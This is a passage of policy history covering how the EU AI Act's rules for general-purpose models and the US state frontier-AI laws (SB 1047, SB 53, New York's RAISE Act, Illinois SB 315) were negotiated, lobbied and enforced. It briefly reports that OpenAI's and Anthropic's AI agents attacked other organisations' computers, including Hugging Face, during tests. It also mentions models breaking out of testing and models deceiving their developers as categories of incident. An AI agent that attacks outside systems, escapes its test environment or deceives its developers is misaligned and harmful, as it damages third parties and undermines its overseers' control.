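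Safety researchers were concerned with what the most capable models might do. A rule for hiring software will not prevent a model from helping someone make a weapon. For the final negotiations, the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked that the law cover general-purpose systems however their makers released them, and that a European AI Office discuss planned releases with developers.

Smaller firms that built on other companies' models had a commercial reason to want the rules to place duties on the models' developers. A twenty-person company that sells recruitment software, for example, can't document how OpenAI trained the model it uses. In the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), the Spanish government, which chaired the Council that autumn, described both the Council's and Parliament's texts as attempts to share responsibility more fairly along the AI supply chain.

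These groups hardly needed to bargain with one another, because Parliament could write a clause for each of them into the same law. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft dated 6 December, includes biological weapons and models that copy themselves, which safety researchers feared, in the same list of risks as bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. But the allies did not all trust each other. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought talk of existential risk helped large companies gain access to politicians and distracted from harm AI was already doing.

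### American developers and European start-ups

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings about AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. The group draws a campaigner's conclusions, but its counts come from official records. The counts show who had access to lawmakers and officials, but they are weaker evidence of whose demands were met.

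OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that his company would leave Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat. Microsoft wanted the rules to drop references to independent experts and exempt models not on the market. Microsoft also called the disclosure of copyrighted material "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google and Meta also objected to the disclosure. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

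The companies disagreed on some points. In October, negotiators considered a top tier of duties for the most capable models, with regular checks by outside auditors. Microsoft responded that the law should cover only that tier, while Google asked negotiators to reject it.

European start-ups had more influence over their own governments. Mistral, a French model developer, was only a few months old and had 22 employees, but Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs and an ally of President Emmanuel Macron, led its lobbying. In 2022, while in office, O had said that Europe needed more regulation of AI. A year later he wrote that the rules for foundation models would effectively ban European ones. He also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, against the bill. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings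 with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company told them that the law should regulate the uses of AI but not the models.

On 10 November 2023, France, Germany and other large countries asked to drop the planned rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, said he would have given the law at most a 10 per cent chance of passing that day, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

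A week later Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They called it "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a model card, a short document describing a model's capabilities, limits and testing. A public body could check these cards, but "no sanctions would be applied initially". Sanctions might follow if developers repeatedly broke the codes without correcting the problem, but only after a study of what had gone wrong. In Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), a Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

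The three governments also opposed a two-tier system, which is surprising because stricter rules for the largest models would have raised costs for Mistral's American rivals. According to The Decoder, they worried that customers might trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the big American ones. Start-ups that hoped to build very large models also had reason to worry about any duty that would apply to them once they succeeded.

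### The bargain of December 2023

The Council can pass most laws with the votes of 15 of the 27 member states if these represent 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a law requires at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47 per cent between them but were one state short. Almost any fourth government could have joined them to block the law, so Spain had to find terms that the three would accept.

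Spain's draft of 28 November offered them "only very limited obligations". It would have classed a model as a systemic risk, one that might do serious harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) or it had at least 10,000 business users in the EU. The draft of 6 December dropped the user test and lowered the computation threshold to 10^25.

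A factor of ten makes a large difference. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 after about 29 days. They would need most of a year to reach 10^26. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only system above the lower threshold, and outside estimates put its training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. At 10^26, computation alone would have caught nothing then on the market. (California and New York later chose 10^26 for their own laws.)

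The second draft, in December, also limited formal evaluations to the upper tier, the systemic-risk models. The November draft had required them for every general-purpose model. Makers of systemic-risk models would also have to run adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Neither draft required the outside auditors that negotiators had discussed in October.

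Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December, after about 36 hours of talks that also covered police use of AI. The table compares Parliament's position and the three governments' paper with the act.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to reduce risk | All foundation models | No tiers; codes of conduct and model cards | Only models with systemic risk |
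| Information for firms that build on a model | Required | Through model cards | Required |
| Training data | Public summary of copyrighted material | No specific duty | Public summary of all content, and a policy on respecting copyright |
| Open-source models | Covered | No special rule | Exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines |

A developer that trains a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Commission and can try to show that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also add smaller models to this tier. Developers of models in this tier must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at this scale at tens of millions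 of euros and said that only a handful of companies were doing it.

Open-source developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run or change it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how Macron openly lobbied for exemptions that would help Mistral. LAION, a German non-profit, also campaigned for open source. The act exempts these developers from providing the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training data. Rights holders therefore kept the requirements they wanted even where open-source developers won an exemption.

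Rights groups did less well, because the final text dropped most of the checks on fundamental rights that Parliament had wanted for every foundation model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the act "perfectly manageable". This suggests that the concessions had satisfied the strongest domestic opponents, though Mistral could accept the law partly because the largest duties fell on other companies.

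In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was investing €15 million. Some members of Parliament asked whether the start-up had been lobbying for Microsoft all along. The two companies' interests overlapped, but the timing of the deal does not show that they had coordinated. Parliament approved the act in March by 523 votes to 46.

### The code of practice

The act states developers' duties in general terms. It requires a developer to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, for example, without specifying how many tests are enough. The Commission therefore had independent experts write a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties took effect. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to makers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does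 not sign must show another way that it obeys the law.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Companies had another chance to weaken the rules while the experts were drafting the code. In Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl said large technology firms had "structural advantages" in the process from early on. The companies' signatures are therefore weak evidence that the code is strict, but they make it harder for these companies to claim later that nobody could comply.

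### Powers and first requests

For the first year, the duties were law but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. This was close to the sanction-free trial that France, Germany and Italy had asked for, except that the act set its end date, 2 August 2026, in advance. Since that date, the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, while the maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million.

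The AI Office, which supervises model makers for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and testing by outsiders. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Companies have extra time to comply for models already on sale before August 2025, so some of these companies may not yet have broken the law. But since more than 30 had done neither, a duty without a penalty seems not to have been enough to make a good part of the industry act.

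cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the EU asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about safety. Both had admitted that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked other organisations' computers during tests. One target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

These cases have exposed a possible gap in the act. In 2023 Microsoft asked for an exemption for models not on the market, and the act's definition leaves out models used for research and development before release. Some lawyers conclude that the act does not reach a model still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during a test but do apply if the model breaks out and affects the EU market. If a company disputes the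 official's reading, the courts will have to decide whether the act covers some of the incidents that most worried its supporters.

As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a fine or corrective order against a provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission has not stressed guilt or penalties so far, and a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. Four months is too short to tell much about enforcement.

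The office has at least given some of the law's supporters a way to monitor compliance. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. Rights holders, who have a continuing financial stake in enforcement, can use the published summaries to look for their work.

### The amending law of 2026

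The act was first seriously revised before the Commission could fine anyone. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposals for this and other digital laws with the positions of large technology firms and found many similarities. The similarities are clearer evidence of a shared aim than of who persuaded whom, since European companies also had much to gain from a delay.

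The duties on model makers stayed in force, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule. One likely reason is that the strictest model rules apply to a few developers, while the high-risk rules apply to banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers across Europe. EU governments did try to restrain the Commission. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a Council draft that narrowed the authority of the Commission's AI Office over certain AI systems.

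In the same law, Parliament and the Council agreed to a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators who were relaxing one part of the act could point to a popular prohibition in another.

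### Why it was easier than in the United States

Most of the companies subject to the strictest rules are American and employ relatively few Europeans, so a European politician who offends them risks less than a senator from California would. France provides a rough test of how much this matters. Its government proposed duties for general-purpose systems in 2022, before Mistral existed, but led the resistance to them in 2023, when it had Mistral to protect as a national champion. Mistral was not the only change, since ChatGPT had also made governments more anxious about falling behind. But the compromise that ended the dispute put the heaviest duties above a threshold that no European model had yet reached.

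Legislators could also attach the rules on foundation models to the AI Act, which was already far advanced. Governments wanted the rest of the Act, and the European elections of June 2024 set a deadline. A separate bill would have been much easier to abandon. The voting rules also helped, because three governments with nearly half of the EU's population could not block the bill by themselves the way a filibustering minority can in the American Senate.

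*General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rules apply to any American company that wants to operate in Europe. Foreign companies can refuse to sell there, but they would give up a market of some 450 million people.

But these companies can turn to their own government for help. In August 2023 the United States sent European negotiators suggested edits. Under one of them, experts who check foundation models would need only be "sufficiently" independent. By 2025 Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were together spending more than €35 million a year on lobbying over EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. A large fine under the act would most likely fall on an American company, and the Commission would then have to defend it against the US government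 as well as in court.

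## State laws on frontier AI in the United States, 2024–2026

The strictest European rules fell mainly on foreign companies, whereas an American state that tries to bind the same companies may face opposition from their investors, lobbyists and employees within the state. California's legislature passed the first such bill in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. With support from some frontier AI developers, California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on those developers that are less strict than the vetoed bill.

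A state can make a developer disclose how it handles dangerous models, make it hire an outside auditor, or limit what it may build and release. California's first bill would have done all three, but the laws that passed rely mostly on disclosure.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. It dealt with "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

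Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer would not have been allowed to release the model or to use it for anything except training, testing and complying with the law.

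The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care. In deciding whether a company had done so, a court could have compared its precautions with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. It would therefore have been harder to act against a careless developer if the rest of the industry was just as careless.

From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

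A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. If there was no harm or imminent threat, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

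The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models, whose approval would be needed for any later change in the computing thresholds. Its nine seats included one for the AI industry, one for the open-source community and one for an expert in AI safety. Much like New York's Industrial Board of 1913, it would have given several interested groups a continuing role.

### Who supported it and who fought it

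Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety worried about AI catastrophes, and its founder, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Encode Justice, a movement founded by teenagers, wanted young people to have a voice on AI. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group, wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies partly on anonymous supporters of the bill, one clause came from the third group. That group had proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who could not afford to train large models, and the sponsors apparently agreed to combine their wish lists. CalCompute was thus a visible reward for a partner, but not a guaranteed one, because the clause would take effect only if the legislature later funded it.

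The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and other unions backed SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor was mostly about AI that copies actors' voices and takes their work, which the bill did not address. Dean Ball, a policy writer who criticised the bill, noted that Encode had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members and that some of them dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe. He thought they just liked anything that hurt AI. A later open letter from people in show business showed a more specific interest in catastrophic risk.

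Musk's endorsement also helped, because opponents had described the bill as the work of Democrats hostile to progress, and that description was hard to apply to him. The bill would have bound his own company, xAI, if its models crossed the thresholds. Musk had also warned about AI for years, so his support was not necessarily an attempt to burden his rivals.

OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the largest AI companies, opposed SB 1047. Their opposition is good evidence against the claim, made by many opponents, that the bill was a plot by large AI companies to regulate small competitors out of business. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener accepted many of them, it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

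Investors were among the bill's most determined opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned publicly against it, and Ron Conway, a billionaire investor and one of Newsom's biggest donors, reportedly lobbied against it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other members of Congress from California also opposed the bill, although it came from legislators in their own party. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

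Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had funded, argued that the shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI. The bill's final text doesn't support this, because it required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. The ban on risky releases was a more serious problem for open source, because a developer cannot take back model weights it has published, while a company that sells access to a model can add safeguards later.

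Opponents published a poll whose question described the bill in hostile terms. The two sides then agreed on a fairer wording, and a poll that used it found that Californians supported the bill by 62 per cent to 25.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. (Astral Codex Ten gives slightly different totals.) Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The coalition had enough votes for an override in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

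### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should face enforceable consequences. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, and that it was not based on enough evidence.

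The bill's supporters did not believe Newsom. Nobody had asked for a law that covered small developers, and opponents had demanded assurances that it wouldn't. Astral Codex Ten points instead to Conway, who had helped organise technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to help defeat it. Newsom therefore had reason to listen to Conway, but this does not show that Conway decided the matter.

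Newsom's later conduct is better evidence of his reasons for the veto. A year afterward, he signed a law that also applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the size threshold cannot have been a decisive objection. His complaint about strict standards may have been sincere, since the new law had hardly any.

Some supporters of SB 1047 warned that the industry had just rejected the mildest bill it would ever see. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast associated with effective altruism, asked whether they should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one large bill. Ball called that "an unholy alliance" and suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller measures on subjects such as transparency, whistleblower protection and audits. California and Illinois ended up much closer to Ball's suggestion, and the next law was milder than SB 1047.

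### SB 53 and the price of a signature

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a panel of advisers that included Li. Wiener drew on principles from the panel's report for his next bill, SB 53. A California Legislature (2025) analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

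The table compares the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Trained a model with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Trained a model with over 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company writes, publishes and follows its own |
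| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to do it | No rule |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees, including contractors | New protections cover employees who work on safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No rule |
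| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded |

The new law added a requirement that large developers send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. It also bars them from making false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether they follow their own plans. Labour organisations also get three of the 14 seats on the group that will plan CalCompute, again only if the legislature provides the money.

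SB 53 also defines incidents much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 included any case in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If an attack like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 injured nobody, it would therefore not clearly be reportable in California unless it fell under another part of the definition, such as the one for models that deceive their developers.

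Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It argued that the bill would legally require what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety disclosures to compete. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The extra cost to Anthropic was therefore small, and rivals that published less would have to do more. The mill owners who asked for factory inspectors in 1833 had a similar interest.

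SB 53 also gives companies some protection from having to follow several sets of rules. It overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents in place of its own.

Support in the legislature grew only in the Assembly. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records 59 votes there for SB 53, 11 more than SB 1047 had received, though an election had changed the membership. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Wiener could have passed a bill without the extra votes, but he needed Newsom's signature. In the course of getting it, the bill lost the limits on release, the audits and most of the fine.

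Anthropic's endorsement probably helped, but it can't be the main reason for the different result, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the company's cautious support.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores sponsored it. The bill prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require audits (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

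The RAISE Act also addressed Newsom's concern about small models. A developer can use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, a process called distillation. The act would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul had more options than Newsom had used, because a governor of New York can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it soon afterwards (New York Law Journal, 2025). Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The two sides reached a stalemate before legislative leaders won back some of their provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

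Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals the act's original text and replaces it.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
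| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An "unreasonable risk" is hard to measure in advance, but that doesn't explain why the fines fell by 90%. Andrews says in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

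New York's legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although it now applies to California's narrower list. Their more durable gain was a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must pay for the office, which can make rules and, from 2028, will publish an annual report that may recommend changes to the law. A large developer must also file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. Any company that files the form and pays meets this licence-like requirement, whatever its models can do.

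### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. It passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois act uses the same thresholds as the California and New York laws, and much of the same language, but it requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor's full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets a redacted summary.

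The audit requirement divided the industry. TechNet, a lobby of technology executives, objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards existed. The objection has some merit, because a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards gives an auditor little to check. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work. The Secure AI Project also supported the audits.

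Lawmakers kept the audit requirement but made concessions. Amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets, partly in response to Anthropic and Senate Republicans. They also moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. Only the attorney general can seek fines, of up to $3 million per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act stops local governments in Illinois from regulating AI.

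Lawyers disagree about when some duties begin. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) puts most of them in January 2028, including the audits and incident reports. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most provisions start in January 2027.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also included annual audits. The most likely reason it changed its position is that Illinois required much less. An audit under SB 1047 would have tested whether a company had met a legal standard of care, while an Illinois audit compares a company's conduct with its own promises. OpenAI also had to follow similar rules in California and would soon have to in New York, so the Illinois rules added little work apart from the audit.

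A common template also helps the reformers. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 per cent of the country's people but about 40 per cent of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). They hope this will make their rules a national standard in practice.

### How far the laws bind

| Measure | Disclosure | Outside audit | Legal limit on dangerous releases |
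|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Yes | Yearly | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York, replaced) | Yes | No | Yes |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York, from January 2027) | Yes | No | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois, audits from 2028) | Yes | Yearly | No |

The three enacted laws go further than voluntary pledges because they require a company to follow the safety framework it publishes. If a developer promises not to release any model that gives expert help with biological weapons and then releases one, the state can fine it. But the company can also change its framework. California and New York require it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but neither law sets a minimum standard for frameworks, so a developer can legally weaken a promise if it discloses the change.

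This gives journalists, employees and rival companies something to cite. A company may find a public retreat embarrassing, but that will not stop a developer willing to accept the embarrassment.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company above the $500 million threshold. A state could seek fines for several violations at once, but the fines do not rise with the cost of the model or, as in the EU, with the size of the company.

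In California and New York, a start-up with little revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model and disclose critical incidents. But the penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large developers, so a start-up that fails to make these disclosures faces no fine under either law. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have treated a well-funded start-up much like an established company, because they considered training spending rather than revenue.

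The other weak point is detection, because without an audit a state has to rely on the company's own reports or on an employee who comes forward. Britain's early factory laws similarly relied on workers to inform on their employers. SB 53 gives such employees more protection than those laws did. It bans retaliation against staff who work on safety risks, requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, and makes a company accused of retaliation prove that it had another reason. The Illinois auditor will be the first outsider with a legal duty to check, though the developer will choose and pay the auditor.

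### Connecticut, more bills in California, and Utah

Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed it at a hearing in March and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Such defeats appear to be unusual. By the association's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, about one in nine.

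In California, OpenAI and Anthropic backed two further bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Developers could gain from both bills, since the first offered them legal protection and the second would make it easier to find an accepted auditor. Neither original bill limited what a company could release.

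In Utah, even a mild bill failed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had worked in sales at Google, wrote HB 286 with almost the same thresholds as SB 53. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. To address parents' concerns, it would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors were likely to access.

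HB 286 cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026 the White House, which wanted a single national standard in place of state AI laws, wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House offered no amendment that could have saved the bill, so Fiefia could not bargain as Wiener and Bores had done. The order of events suggests that the letter contributed a great deal to the bill's failure, though some senators may have had other doubts.

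In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. He will join the Senate, which did not pass his bill. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but his quarrel with a Republican White House plainly did not turn most of them against him.

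## The United States Congress and AI, 2025–2026

Only Congress can write the single national standard that the White House wanted when it opposed Utah's bill. The AI industry's allies tried twice in 2025 to get Congress to block state regulation. Both attempts failed, the first after opposition from an alliance of state officials, unions, child-safety advocates and populist Republicans. Groups like these have found it much harder to get Congress to pass a law they want. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted no binding safety rules for frontier AI developers, though several bills would create them.

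### The ten-year freeze

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget bill that contained much of President Trump's programme. The Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority, so Democrats could not filibuster it. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had voted for it without knowing about the freeze and would otherwise have voted no.

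Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter against the freeze because it threatened a law her state had just passed to protect children. The Texas legislature meets only every two years, so it could not have responded until 2027. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors supported the budget bill but refused to give up their states' powers. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon objected to letting "tech bros" go unregulated for a decade. Union leaders and left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey also opposed the freeze. Other critics of AI worried about copyright or jobs, and some evangelicals believed that nothing people build should supersede human beings.

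The objectors could disagree about what states should do with their powers. Paxton, for example, wanted Texas to keep regulation light, while Bernie Sanders wanted far more regulation.

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. Three of them, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, opposed the freeze. With every Democrat but no other Republican, they would have had 50 votes to remove it, one too few. Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly supported the freeze, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened it to five years and exempted a few kinds of law.

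Lord Althorp had divided the ten-hours alliance in 1833 with a similar partial concession. This time Bannon and others heard about the offer and complained to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, then moved to strike out the freeze. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

The margin makes the alliance look stronger than it was. Since only one senator voted to keep the freeze, nearly all of its supporters must have voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group, recalled that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Still, the result suggests that few senators wanted to defend the freeze in public.

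### The defence bill and the executive order

Later that year supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving money from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme for purposes other than building networks.

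An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order may have discouraged some legislators, but New York, Connecticut and Illinois completed AI laws in the following months. On 20 March 2026 the White House turned back to Congress and published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

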